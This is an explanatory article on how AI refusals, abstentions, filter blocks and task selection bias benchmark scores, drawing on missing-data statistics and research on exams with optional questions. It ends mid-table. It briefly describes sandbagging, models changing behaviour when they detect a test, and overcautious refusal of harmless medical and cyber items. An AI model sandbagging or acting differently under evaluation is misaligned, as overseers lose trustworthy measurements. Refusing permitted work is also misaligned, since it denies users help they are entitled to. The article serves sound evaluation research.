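# How letting AI models decline or choose tasks distorts capability and safety measurement

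## What a test score means when the model can decline

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. AI developers run benchmarks to compare models, researchers use them to follow progress, and regulators use them as evidence about whether a system is safe to release. The result is usually a single percentage, which people read much like an exam mark, assuming that a model with 70 per cent can do more than a model with 54.

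That reading works as long as the model attempts every task, but current language models often don't. Developers train them to admit ignorance and turn down harmful requests, and some developers add a separate filter that blocks certain requests before they reach the model. A model may also fail a test on purpose or work on a different task from the one set. The percentage then depends on both how well the model performs and which tasks it attempted, and nobody can separate the two using the percentage alone.

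### From tasks to a percentage

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) treats a benchmark as a dataset combined with a performance metric. For arithmetic, the dataset might be 100 pairs of two-digit numbers. The evaluator puts each pair in a prompt, such as a request for the sum, and sends it to the model. The model's output counts as its attempt. A grader compares the output with the correct sum and records a 1 or a 0, and the evaluator averages the 100 marks. For essays or diagnoses, the grader may be a person or a second model with a marking guide.

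*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adds the evaluated subject, an element that is easy to overlook. Evaluators should identify the system by name and version and describe its operational context, including whether they tested the model through a bare API or a finished assistant.

An average test score can estimate two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Both measures rely on the evaluator deciding which tasks count. Benchmark accuracy must include every test question in the denominator. Generalized accuracy requires the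 test questions to represent the wider universe, which they cannot do if the model has declined the ones that suited it least. If a model declines 40 of 100 questions and the evaluator averages the other 60, the model has helped choose the questions that determine its score.

### Capability, propensity and delivered performance

Capability is what a model can do when it tries and nothing blocks it. Harding and Sharadin say a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They use quotation marks because their account doesn't require a model to be an agent with intentions, but it does require a distinction between competence and performance. Someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery still has that skill in a badly lit room, although he may well get the vases wrong there. Similarly, a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get around safety training, changes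 the test conditions but not the model's ability, so a model may correctly answer a question it refused under an ordinary prompt.

Propensity is what a model tends to do when the choice is its own. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, draw the line in the same place, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain why the two need different mathematics. Psychometricians commonly model the chance of success on a task as

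P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the subject's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is a positive number for how sharply success depends on the difference between them, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A tendency can hurt by being too weak or too strong, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂ and multiply two such curves:

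P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A rescales the product so that its peak, midway between the limits, equals 1. One tendency that Romero and colleagues measured is directly relevant to declining: ultracrepidarianism, the readiness to give opinions on things one does not know. A model with too much of it invents answers to unanswerable questions, and a model with too little stays silent on questions it could have got right. They report that adding this tendency to measures of capability made a difference in predicting success on benchmarks such as TimeQA and MentalQA, where half the questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. Scores on such tests partly reflect readiness to answer, whether or not anyone meant to measure it.

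Delivered performance is what a user of the released product receives, with refusals, filters and fallbacks (second models that answer when the first refuses or a filter stops the request) included. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, asks how much of a model's capability its users actually get. A hospital buying an assistant needs to know its delivered performance. An official deciding how closely to guard a model against theft needs to know its capability, because a thief may be able to remove whatever keeps the model from using it. Propensity matters most to someone who plans to leave the model working unsupervised.

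Whether a content filter counts as part of a model is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, the trained network that scores each possible next piece of text, and treat content filters as background conditions of the test. But they also hold that a feature that stays fixed across all evaluations may reasonably count as part of the model. A filter is close to fixed for an outside tester who can reach the system only through it, but not for a developer who can switch it off. The tester and the developer can therefore publish different scores under one model name and both be right about what they tested.

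### Ways a task goes unattempted

Abstention is declining to answer because the answer is uncertain or unknown. The model makes this choice, and the evaluator can usually see it because the output contains some form of "I don't know". Abstaining may be the correct response. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models that answer from supplied documents, includes unanswerable questions on which a model earns credit by declining for the right reason. Many researchers, as in that benchmark's name, use "refusal" for both abstention and refusal proper. By contrast, *JMed48k* (2026), built from Japanese medical licensing examinations, gave no credit for abstaining when the testers removed the images from its questions. Models of the GPT-5 family sometimes returned an empty answer with a note that the figure was missing, and the scoring rule marked these responses wrong.

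Refusal is declining a task because of its content or purpose, whether or not the model could do it. It usually follows a policy that the developer trained into the model. Outright refusals are easy to spot. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical test, counted only responses that explicitly declined and offered nothing of substance, and found that GPT-4o refused none of 400 questions in English, 1.5 per cent in Swahili and 2 per cent in Zulu. Those differences may come from the provider's policies as well as from the model, so they are poor evidence about medical knowledge. Partial refusals, such as an answer that is vague at the essential step, are much harder to catch. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that subtle refusals may not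 show up in aggregate figures, and advises evaluators to read the transcripts.

In a filter block, a classifier, which is a separate program that screens for risky content, stops the request, so the tested model never completes it. The interface determines what the evaluator can see. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict a software environment's response to an action, and four Claude models left thousands of items without a usable answer. The provider's interface marked each of these items with a special stop reason, which made them easy to count, and gave the policy area, nearly always cyber security. It did not show which content had triggered the classifier, and the provider acknowledges that its safeguards can also stop harmless work.

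Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's capability on a test without saying so. No results appear to be missing, because the model answers every task and a deliberate error looks like an honest one. The model may choose to underperform, or a person may have trained or instructed it to. The International Network notes that a model's behaviour may shift when cues in the input suggest a test, and that the model may have detected a test even if its output doesn't mention one.

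Finally, a model that can choose from a menu of tasks, or drop one task and start another, may pick the tasks it prefers, within the options that the evaluator or the product allows. To see these choices, the evaluator needs a log of the tasks offered and the tasks taken, because the finished work alone doesn't show which tasks the model passed over.

Test records often don't show why a model gave no answer. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, 41 of 4,012 responses were blank. Graders gave each a zero, and the records do not fully explain why the models failed to answer. Testing software can also misclassify declines. *JudgeSense* (2026) examined models that act as graders and found that one declined a quarter of the items on relevance, while another, given identical prompts, declined none. Software that requires a verdict in a fixed format may log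 those declines as formatting errors, leading the evaluator to look for a fault that does not exist. Evaluators can avoid some of this confusion by documenting whether safeguards were on or off and justifying the choice, as the International Network asks.

### Three scores for one test

Suppose two models take a test of 100 tasks. Model A attempts all of them and solves 70. Model B attempts 60 and solves 54, and it would solve 14 of the other 40 if it were made to try them.

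| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (share of tasks attempted) | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy on attempted tasks | 70/100 = 70% | 54/60 = 90% |
| Full-set score | 70/100 = 70% | 54/100 = 54% |
| Forced-attempt score | 70/100 = 70% | (54 + 14)/100 = 68% |

B leads by 20 points on attempted-task accuracy, which divides successes by attempts. It trails by 16 points on the full-set score, which divides successes by all the tasks set and so counts a declined task as a failure. It trails by 2 points on the forced-attempt score, which is the success rate when the model must attempt every task, but a 2-point gap would mean little in a test of this size.

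The relation between the scores is simple. Write c for coverage, p for accuracy on attempted tasks, and q for the success rate that the model would have on the declined tasks if it had to attempt them. Then

full-set score = cp,

forced-attempt score = cp + (1 − c)q,

selection effect = p − forced-attempt score = (1 − c)(p − q).

For B, the selection effect is 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.22, the 22-point gap between 90 and 68. The effect is zero if the model attempts every task or if the declined tasks are just as hard for it as the rest, so a high rate of declining does not by itself make accuracy on attempted tasks misleading. The effect can also be negative. If B would have solved 38 of the 40 declined tasks, its forced-attempt score would be 92, slightly higher than its 90 on attempted tasks. Filters can easily produce this pattern because they sort requests by topic, not difficulty.

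An ordinary test run yields c and p but not q; the example simply assumes the 14 successes. An evaluator who forces the attempts must still interpret them with care, because some will succeed by luck. If the tasks are questions with four options, blind guessing would solve about 10 of the 40, so 14 successes would be weak evidence of knowledge. All three scores also rest on the assumption that the attempts are honest. If A could solve 85 tasks but failed 15 of them on purpose, its coverage would still be 100 per cent and every row of the table would still show 70.

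Which score to use depends on the question. The forced-attempt score comes closest to measuring capability. The full-set score approximates the performance a user would get if they had no fallback and their tasks resembled those in the test. *JMed48k* also uses this score because its fixed denominator stops a model from raising its apparent accuracy by abstaining on difficult items. Accuracy on attempted tasks suits a user who can easily pass the declined work to someone else.

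Gaps as wide as B's occur in published results. On GlobeBench, Claude Opus 5.5 declined 41 per cent of the 1,632 items. It scored 26.35 per cent with those items counted as failures and 44.93 per cent on the remainder. Saban and colleagues report both figures but warn against comparing the higher one with other models' scores, since it depends on which items the model "chose to answer". In fact, a classifier outside the model blocked nearly all of the declined items. There is no forced-attempt score for comparison, because the blocked requests left no complete answer to grade.

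### Errors in both directions

As a measure of ability, B's 90 per cent is too high, and its full-set score may be too low. How much harm this underestimate does depends on what the declined tasks were about.

Suppose the 40 declined tasks were questions on how to make a dangerous pathogen. B scores zero on them, but it could answer 14, or 35 per cent, and someone who got past its refusals would obtain those answers. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, measures knowledge, resistance and harm separately because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse, and a harm score covers only the responses the model gave. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Reading a zero that comes from refusal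 as inability adds to that underestimate.

Tests of a model's conduct can also lose information when it refuses. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports that one small model, Llama 3.1 (8B), refused unevenly across groups. A bias test that discards refusals before scoring cannot detect that unevenness. The finding comes from a single model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but any test that drops refusals has this gap if the model sometimes refuses.

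If the 40 declined tasks were harmless questions that an overcautious filter wrongly flagged as dangerous, B's zero on them makes a capable model look weak. In a real case, Claude Fable 5 refused 99.4 per cent of the items in a test of rare-disease diagnosis and scored 0.36 per cent. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) does not treat that score as a measure of diagnostic capability. The score would still be a fair estimate of how much the product would help a clinician who had no fallback.

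## What can be inferred about the tasks that were not attempted

In the example above, model B's forced-attempt score of 68 per cent depended on assuming that it would have succeeded at 14 of the 40 tasks it declined. Missing answers were a problem long before AI, for survey statisticians when people didn't reply and for examination boards when candidates chose which questions to answer. Between them, they have worked out how much one can conclude about missing answers without assumptions, and what one must assume to conclude more.

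### The selection effect as a covariance

Let R be 1 for a task that the model attempts and 0 for a task that it declines. Let Y be 1 if the model would succeed on the task when made to attempt it, and 0 if it would fail. Every task has a value of Y, but the evaluator observes it only where R is 1. With E for the average over all the tasks in the test, the coverage c, the accuracy on attempted tasks p and the forced-attempt score f are

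c = E[R],

p = E[RY] / E[R],

f = E[Y].

Subtracting f from p gives the selection effect:

p − f = (E[RY] − E[R]E[Y]) / E[R] = Cov(R, Y) / c.

The covariance in the numerator measures how much more often attempts and would-be successes coincide than they would if the two were unrelated. For B, E[RY] is 0.54 and E[R]E[Y] is 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.408, so the covariance is 0.132. Dividing by 0.6 gives 0.22, as before.

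It helps to write the covariance in terms of the correlation r between R and Y:

p − f = r · √((1 − c)/c) · √(f(1 − f)).

This expression does not include the number of tasks. Enlarging a benchmark from 100 tasks to 10,000 gives a more precise estimate of p, but leaves p just as far from f if the model keeps declining in the same way. When coverage is low, even a weak tendency to decline tasks the model would fail can produce a large gap. B's correlation is fairly strong, at about 0.58, but with a correlation of only 0.2 and the same forced-attempt score of 68, the gap would be 2 points at 95 per cent coverage and 14 points at 30 per cent.

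The same problem affects comparisons between models. The difference between two models in accuracy on attempted tasks equals the difference in their forced-attempt scores plus the difference in their selection effects. B's selection effect of 22 points turns its 2-point deficit against model A into a 20-point lead. The two effects would have cancelled out if both models had declined in the same way, but there is little reason to expect that, because developers train their models to different policies.

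### Worst-case bounds

Suppose the evaluator is unwilling to assume anything about the declined tasks. B might have failed all 40, which would put its forced-attempt score at 54 per cent, or solved all 40, which would put it at 94. In general,

cp ≤ f ≤ cp + (1 − c),

and the width of the interval is simply the share of tasks that the model declined. The lower end is the full-set score. As an estimate of capability, then, the full-set score is the most pessimistic figure that the results allow. A's 70 per cent lies inside B's interval, so the test alone can't settle which of the two is more capable.

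The bounds can be wide when applied to published results. On GlobeBench, Claude Opus 5.5's forced-attempt score could be anywhere from 26 to nearly 68 per cent. Claude Fable 5 refused nearly every item on the test of rare-disease diagnosis, so its interval covers almost the entire scale. These ranges apply only to the tasks in the test, and an evaluator who wants to generalise to similar tasks must also add sampling error.

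The most reliable way to narrow the interval is to get B to attempt some of the tasks it declined. Each attempt narrows the interval by one point, whatever the outcome, and if the evaluator picks the tasks at random, B's success rate on them also estimates its rate on the remaining declined tasks. Without more attempts, the evaluator has to rely on assumptions. If the tasks are questions with four options, blind guessing alone should raise the lower end to about 64. If B would do no better on declined tasks than on attempted ones, the upper end falls to 54 + 36 = 90. That assumption is sensible for a model that abstains when unsure, but unsafe for a filter that sorts by topic. Breaking the results down by subject doesn't help by itself, because the bounds for each subject average out to the same 54 and 94.

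### Why an answer is missing

To get a single estimate rather than a range, the evaluator needs a view on why the model declined. Most statisticians use a classification that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* gives it in compact form for test answers. Let M record which answers are missing, and divide the full set of answers Y into those the evaluator observed, Y_obs, and those that are missing, Y_mis. Answers are missing completely at random if

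P(M | Y) = P(M),

so that the pattern of gaps has nothing to do with any answer, observed or not. They are missing at random if

P(M | Y) = P(M | Y_obs),

so that the gaps may depend on what the evaluator observed but, given that, not on the missing answers themselves. If the gaps still depend on Y_mis, the answers are missing not at random.

The term "missing at random" is misleading, because such answers can be missing systematically. Patterson (2013), in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*, gives the example of an examinee's gender determining which answers are missing. If the evaluator has recorded gender, those answers are still missing at random. For a language model, answers lost to a dropped connection are a fair example of answers missing completely at random. If a filter blocked half the chemistry questions and a tenth of the law questions, without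 regard to anything else about them, the answers would be missing at random to an evaluator who had the subject labels. When a model stays silent because it would have been wrong, its answers are missing not at random.

Patterson, following Rubin, explains that an analyst can estimate ability from the observed answers alone if the other answers are missing at random and the parameters that determine which answers are missing are distinct from those being estimated. Statisticians call this property ignorability. When answers are missing not at random, the analyst also has to model the choice of which tasks to attempt.

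Declined tasks usually belong in that last group, where the gaps depend on the missing answers themselves. Developers train models to abstain where they would probably be wrong, and the better this training works, the stronger that dependence becomes. Refusals and filter blocks depend on the content of the request, so an evaluator who knew exactly what had triggered each one might be able to treat the answers as missing at random. But evaluators rarely know that, and on GlobeBench they had only a policy area to go by. If the most alarming requests within an area are also the most technically demanding, blocking is still related to whether the model would have succeeded, even after the evaluator adjusts for the area.

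The observed answers can't settle the question either. B's results would be the same whether it could have solved 36 of the declined tasks (90 per cent, as on the attempted ones) or only 14. Telling these cases apart would require B's answers to the tasks it declined.

### Three corrections and their assumptions

Inverse-probability weighting uses results on the attempted tasks to estimate results on the declined ones. For each kind of task, the evaluator estimates π, the probability that the model attempts it, and counts each success 1/π times. Suppose B was given 50 law tasks and 50 chemistry tasks. It attempted 45 of the law tasks and solved 42, but attempted only 15 of the chemistry tasks and solved 12. Each success in law counts 50/45 times and each success in chemistry 50/15 times, for a total of 46.7 + 40 = 86.7 successes in 100 tasks. The weighting corrects for B's avoidance of chemistry,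 which lowers the estimate from 90 to about 87. The estimate is still far above 68 because B also avoided the tasks it would have failed within each subject.

The method assumes that, among tasks of the same recorded kind, whether the model declines is unrelated to whether it would have succeeded. It also requires the model to attempt some tasks of every kind. If a filter had blocked all the chemistry tasks, there would be no chemistry successes to multiply. If the model rarely attempts a kind of task, its few answers get very large weights and can dominate the result.

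James Heckman, an economist, developed a different correction in the 1970s for problems such as estimating wages from people who have jobs, when those who could earn little may have stayed out of work. His selection model allows answers to be missing not at random. In a version for test scores, the model attempts task i if

zᵢγ + uᵢ > 0,

and the score it would get on the task is

yᵢ = xᵢβ + eᵢ.

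Here z holds the recorded features that affect whether the model attempts a task, x holds those that affect how well it does, and γ and β are the weights on them. The terms u and e cover everything unrecorded, and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is positive, the model tends to attempt the tasks on which it does better than their recorded features would suggest. Provided u and e follow a joint normal distribution, with u scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and e having a standard deviation of s, the expected score on an attempted task is

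xᵢβ + ρs · φ(zᵢγ)/Φ(zᵢγ),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The evaluator fits the equation for attempting to all the tasks, computes the ratio φ/Φ for each attempted task, and includes it as an extra term when fitting the scores. That term absorbs the selection, and the remaining part, xβ, predicts the scores on declined tasks as well. Tests marked right or wrong need a variant, but the logic is the same.

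The correction assumes normality. It also calls for a feature that affects whether the model attempts a task but not how well it performs, which is often harder to satisfy in practice. Without such a feature, the correction depends entirely on the exact shape of the normal curve. An evaluator could try to create one by randomly varying an instruction about when to decline, but it is doubtful that this would leave the quality of the attempts unchanged, given how easily changes of wording affect language models.

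Item response models are a third approach. The simplest, the Rasch model, is the earlier formula for the chance of success with a = 1, that is, σ(θ − b). Once the difficulties are on a common scale, the evaluator can estimate a model's ability from whichever tasks it attempted, so a model gains nothing by attempting only easy tasks. This does not correct for a model that can predict which of several equally difficult tasks it would get right, and chooses those. The difficulties may also be wrong if they were estimated from the results of other models that chose their own tasks.

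Psychometricians can model the tendency to answer as a second trait, alongside ability, and assume that once both traits are known, the fact that an answer is missing carries no further information about what it would have been. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, a study built around the 2018 mathematics test of PISA, the international comparison of school students, found in a simulation that this "latent ignorable" treatment typically overestimates average ability. It also found that marking missing answers as wrong can underestimate average ability, and that neither treatment is always less biased than the other. The study favours a more general model, named after Mislevy and Wu, in which the chance that an answer is missing may depend on the answer itself. Even with a general model, the strength of that dependence can't be estimated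 from the observed answers without further assumptions.

The choice of correction for unanswered questions matters only modestly for PISA. *Modeling Not-Reached Items in Cognitive Diagnostic Assessments* reports that non-response to individual questions in the 2018 mathematics data ranged from zero to 17.3 per cent in some countries. Claude Opus 5.5 left questions unanswered on GlobeBench at more than twice the higher rate, so any conclusion about it depends much more on which correction is used.

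### Missing answers in recent work on language models

Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) offer a faster way to fit item response models to large tables of results in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. Their method leaves missing entries out of the calculation. To test how well it works when entries are missing, they simulated tables of 1,000 models and 1,000 questions, 50 times for each setting, and deleted entries in ways meant to represent each of Rubin's classes.

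Qu and colleagues treat safety refusals, slow connections and rate limits as external failures that leave answers missing completely at random. To simulate this, they deleted up to 80 per cent of the entries at random. Their estimates grew less accurate as that share rose, as did those of most competing methods. This is a reasonable test of the software, but it is hard to accept as a description of refusals, because the blocks on GlobeBench fell almost entirely on cyber security and random deletions would not be concentrated in this way. Qu and colleagues seem to see the difficulty, because they also give safety mechanisms as a reason for simulating answers missing not at random.

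That simulation picked questions at random and deleted every wrong answer to them. Only right answers to those questions remained, so even hard ones looked perfectly easy. The standard R package for item response models, mirt, repeatedly failed to produce estimates from these data, but the new method still ranked the simulated models and questions accurately.

That is good news about rankings, but only in a narrow case. The simulation deleted answers from the same questions for every model and kept all answers, right and wrong, to the other questions, so the models could still be compared soundly on those. In practice, one model may hide its failures throughout a test while another attempts everything, so a method that passes this simulation could still rank B above A.

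Some tests give evaluators no way to mark a missing answer wrong. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values, had twenty models choose between two defensible courses of action. A model's score on each axis is the share of its responses that fall on one side, and a refusal falls on neither. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of such scenarios and takes the counted side in half of those it answers. Its score is 50 per cent if the evaluator drops the refusals, but could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent if the model had to answer every scenario. A difference of a few points between two models might therefore come from refusals alone. Dropping refusals is harmless only when the refused scenarios resemble the others. *Refusal Is Not Scored* reported uneven refusals, which is a reason to check before dropping them.

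### Examinations with optional questions

Nobody can check any of these corrections without answers to the declined tasks. Research on school examinations is useful here because several groups of researchers collected answers to the questions that students had declined.

Patterson traces optional questions to an Oxford examination of 1858, whose organisers hoped a wide selection would leave candidates little to complain about. The practice survives mainly in essays and long problems. Its drawback is that candidates who choose different questions are in effect sitting different tests (Wainer, Wang and Thissen, 1991, *How Well Can We Equate Test Forms That Are Constructed by Examinees?*). Examiners normally equate different versions of a test by adjusting the scores for differences in difficulty. To equate versions that candidates have created by choosing questions, examiners need to know how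 each candidate would have done on the questions they skipped.

Letting examinees choose questions can create many versions of a test. Cankar (2010), in *Allowing Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, reports that biology candidates in the Slovenian school-leaving examination chose five questions from nine. That allows 126 combinations, and the 1,206 candidates who sat the paper in spring 2008 used 123 of them. Physics candidates chose four long questions from five. In 2009, two of the five differed in difficulty by 1.28 units on the Rasch scale. For a right-or-wrong question, that is the difference between a 50 per cent and a 78 per cent chance of success.

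Raw success rates would be a poor guide to such differences. As Cankar notes, if able candidates choose the hard question and solve it while weaker ones choose the easy question and struggle, the easy question will appear harder. The Rasch model corrects for this, but only by treating the unanswered questions as missing at random. Cankar defends that assumption by arguing that choice and proficiency have no straightforward association, but that claim itself needs testing.

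Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, tested how students do on questions they would not have chosen. They used 20 multiple-choice questions from the Advanced Placement examination in chemistry, which American school students take for university credit. For three pairs of questions, students marked which one they would rather answer and then had to answer both. Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018), in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*, give the results for one pair. Of the 225 students, only 20 per cent preferred question 12, which was much harder than question 11. Those students did far better on question 11 than on question 12. The students who preferred question 11 outperformed them on both.

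If the students had been given a real choice, half of these answers would have been missing. Only the weaker group would have answered question 12, so it would have looked harder than it was, and question 11 would have looked easier. An examiner who equated the two questions by assuming the missing answers were random would therefore have overestimated the difference in difficulty and overcompensated the students who chose badly. Thissen and colleagues conclude that fair tests can allow choice only when it is unnecessary. Choosing between two questions makes no difference if they are equally hard for everyone. Otherwise, a fair adjustment requires students' answers to the questions they did not choose.

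The experiment was small, and it doesn't show why the students chose as they did. Patterson suggests they may have failed to see which question was harder, misjudged their own knowledge, or had some aim other than the highest score. Essay writers seem to choose better. In a study by Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang that Patterson reviews, students saw two essay topics, picked the one they felt better prepared for, and wrote on both. Depending on the topic they preferred, between 61 and 92 per cent got their higher mark on the one they had picked. Allen, Holland and Thayer later reanalysed the results and found that students who preferred a topic scored significantly higher on it in five of eight samples. The other three showed no significant relationship. The result in the five samples is a positive covariance between attempting and success, like B's.

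Even the direction of selection varies. The stronger chemistry students preferred the easier question, but Cankar cites research in which abler students chose harder questions for the challenge and lost marks as a result. An evaluator can't assume that the direction found in one test or model will hold for another.

### When an analyst may ignore the choice

Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, worked out when a standard item response analysis remains valid although the examinees chose their questions. Let R now stand for the whole pattern of answered and unanswered questions. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the analysis needs two conditions to hold:

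P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, θ, b) = P(R | Y_obs, θ, b),

P(R | Y_obs, θ, b) = P(R | Y_obs).

The upper one requires that examinees can't predict which questions they would get right any better than one could from their ability, the difficulty of the questions and their observed answers. The lower one requires that, among examinees with the same observed answers, stronger examinees don't systematically choose easier or harder questions than weaker ones.

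Bradlow and Thomas simulated what happens when the conditions fail, using 5,000 examinees and 200 questions, of which 50 were compulsory and 150 came in pairs with a choice. When the simulated examinees had foresight, the analysis made the questions look too easy. The error was largest for the optional questions, but it also affected the compulsory ones, which everyone had answered. When the examinees sorted themselves by ability, the analysis made hard questions look harder than they were and easy ones easier, the same distortion as in the chemistry pair.

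Patterson objects that the simulated sorting was extreme. Examinees of above-average ability chose the easier question 95 per cent of the time and the others chose the harder one just as often, whereas real weak examinees are more likely to be unable to tell which is easier. In Patterson's own simulation of essay marking, the stronger half always chose the easier question and the weaker half chose at random, but the estimates of question difficulty and marker severity still had serious problems. Bradlow and Thomas acknowledged that very little was known about how badly real examinees violate the conditions.

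Language models probably violate both the assumption of no foresight and the assumption of no sorting. A model that abstains when it would be wrong has foresight, and its developer will have tried to give it more. Sorting occurs if more capable models decline different tasks than less capable ones do, for instance because their developers screen requests with stricter filters.

Later researchers tried to model the choice itself. In *Item response models for examinee-selected items*, Wang, Jin and colleagues added a term, γ, for how much each examinee benefits from skill in choosing, so the chance of success becomes σ(θ + γ − b). The estimates were almost unbiased when the data were simulated from the same model. However, Pena and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues do not claim valid results when Bradlow and Thomas's conditions fail.

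Liu and Wang, whose work Pena and colleagues also review, instead gave each possible combination of chosen questions its own parameters. This is workable when candidates pick three questions out of five, because there are only ten combinations. Picking 20 out of 50 would require about 94 trillion parameters and ten times as many examinees. A language model that can decline any of 100 tasks has about 10³⁰ possible patterns of declining.

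Pena and colleagues address this by using which questions people tend to choose together to help estimate how difficult those questions are. In simulations with 1,000 examinees choosing 20 questions out of 50, their estimates of difficulty were much better than the standard ones. The method works only if the pattern of joint choices captures everything that links choosing to ability and to the missing answers. Revealing that pattern also takes a large number of examinees, far more than the dozen models a benchmark might have results for.

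### Choice as evidence of ability

There is a respectable case for letting candidates choose their questions, because teachers cover different parts of a subject. An examination in historical reasoning that insists on one period partly measures which period a candidate studied. Linn, Betebenner and Wheeler (1998), in *Problem choice by test takers*, accept that choice may be justified. In the Oregon state assessment, however, they found that scores differed according to which of two problems students had chosen, and they wanted some equating before anyone used the results for high-stakes decisions.

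*Effects of Examinee Choice on a Test of Divergent Thinking* (Powers and Bennett, 1998) describes an experiment in which people taking the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for admission to postgraduate study, had to think up hypotheses about a given situation. According to Patterson, those who chose a prompt scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher on it than those who had no choice, and scores on the chosen prompts also correlated more closely with the total score. This small gain gives some support to the idea that choice lets people show what they can do.

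Thissen and Wainer (1992) argued in *Choosing* that examiners could measure proficiency as reliably from a candidate's choice of questions alone as from traditional marking. They advised examiners to have candidates record their choices before starting, so that examiners would still have some information if a candidate left a chosen question blank.

*A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests* (Culpepper and Balamuta, 2015) describes a way to use this information without losing any answers. In its "answer two, choose one" design, examinees answer both questions in a pair and choose one of them, with a payout that rewards sensible choices. Because no answers are missing, the analyst can model answers and choices together without relying on Bradlow and Thomas's conditions. In the paper's experiment, the choices were about as informative about ability as the answers.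 The design depends on the incentive, because an unrewarded choice could reflect taste as easily as knowledge.

Wainer and Thissen (1994) argue in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing* that letting examinees choose questions doesn't reliably bring out their best performance. They also argue that choice is unfair unless examiners can equate the questions, which requires answers from an unselected and fully motivated sample of examinees. They call choice "anathema to standardized testing" unless the differences between the options are irrelevant to what the test measures.

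Both sides rely on the same fact. If stronger candidates choose differently from weaker ones, their choices are evidence of strength, so any estimate of strength from the remaining answers must take those choices into account. Whether a choice does harm depends on whether it is part of what is being measured. Cankar's example of a harmless choice is a figure skater's music, which the judges don't mark. Patterson's example of a harmful one is a medical licensing test that would let candidates choose between stitching a wound and drawing blood, when a doctor must do both. Likewise, a coding benchmark meant to measure problem-solving could let a model pick the programming language without much harm, but not which bugs to fix.

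The chemistry experiment has a weakness because it needs motivated examinees, and a student who has just marked question 11 as the better option may not try very hard on question 12. The answer to question 12, which would be missing if students answered only the question they preferred, would then be a poor measure of ability. Evaluators of language models can at least record a model's choice in one session and require the answer to the rejected question in another, where the model has no memory of its earlier choice.

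## Accuracy and coverage when a system may abstain

An evaluator who can make a model answer every question, including those it would skip, has data that most examination boards lack and can measure how well the model chooses which questions to answer. Engineers have worked on this problem, now called selective prediction, since the 1950s, when they wanted character-recognition machines to skip characters the machines would probably misread. A selective system combines a predictor that produces an answer to every input with a rule that decides whether to release that answer.

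### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs d, which lies between 0 and 1. If the system's best answer has probability P of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − P. The system should therefore answer when

P > 1 − d

and decline otherwise. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described this as the optimum rule, and it now carries Chow's name. If declining costs a fifth as much as a mistake, the system should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. As Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, the exact probability doesn't matter once it is past the threshold, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. On a yes-or-no question the better option always has a probability of at least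 one half, so declining never pays if d is above 0.5.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of declined inputs changes with the threshold. Answers to inputs exactly at the threshold are wrong with probability d. At d = 0.2, declining another 100 borderline inputs would prevent about 20 wrong answers and lose about 80 correct ones.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. Language models are often overconfident, so a model that applied the rule to its own estimates would answer too often.

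### A curve from ten answers

Much of the later work therefore asks for less than a probability. It needs only a confidence score, which is any number that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The system answers when the score reaches a threshold τ. For N tasks, let sᵢ be the score on task i, let eᵢ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let 1[·] equal 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Then

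coverage c(τ) = (1/N) Σ 1[sᵢ ≥ τ],

selective risk R(τ) = Σ eᵢ · 1[sᵢ ≥ τ] / Σ 1[sᵢ ≥ τ].

Selective risk is the error rate on attempted tasks, or 1 minus the accuracy on them.

Suppose two systems, X and Y, each answer ten questions, and the evaluator sorts each system's answers from most to least confident.

| Coverage | X: answer added | X: selective risk | Y: answer added | Y: selective risk |
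|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0% | wrong | 100% |
| 20% | right | 0% | right | 50% |
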